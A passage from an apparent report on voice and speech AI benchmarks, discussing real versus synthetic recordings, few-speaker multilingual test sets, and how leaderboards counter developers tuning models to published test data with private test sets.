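Some benchmarks, including Audio MultiChallenge and RW-Voice-EQ Bench, avoid the gap by using recordings of people. Real speech can include hesitation and other cues that a TTS script usually leaves out. Hugging Face's *Introducing Real World VoiceEQ* gives the example of a bank's voice agent asking whether a customer recognises a suspicious payment. A firm "yes" and a hesitant one have the same transcript, but the agent should probably follow up on the hesitant one. According to the article, leading models differ far more on RW-Voice-EQ Bench than on traditional benchmarks.

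Tests with real recordings allow much less control than tests with synthetic speech, so when a model fails, the evaluator may not know whether the accent, the noise or the hesitation caused the failure.

Real recordings are expensive to collect, so some collections have very few voices. Costa-jussà and colleagues recorded a reading-comprehension test in 74 languages, using one participant for new recordings in 23 of them and two in the other 51. A low score in one of these languages could be due to an unusual voice or a poor microphone as much as to the language itself.

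Publishing the recordings lets others check the results, but also lets developers tune their models to those recordings. Hugging Face's *Adding Benchmaxxer Repellant to the Open ASR Leaderboard* explains that open data and fixed scoring rules are essential for fair comparison but make such tuning easier, so the leaderboard added private test data in May 2026. With private recordings, outsiders have to trust the organisers to find bad audio and wrong transcripts, such as those left uncorrected in VoxPopuli.
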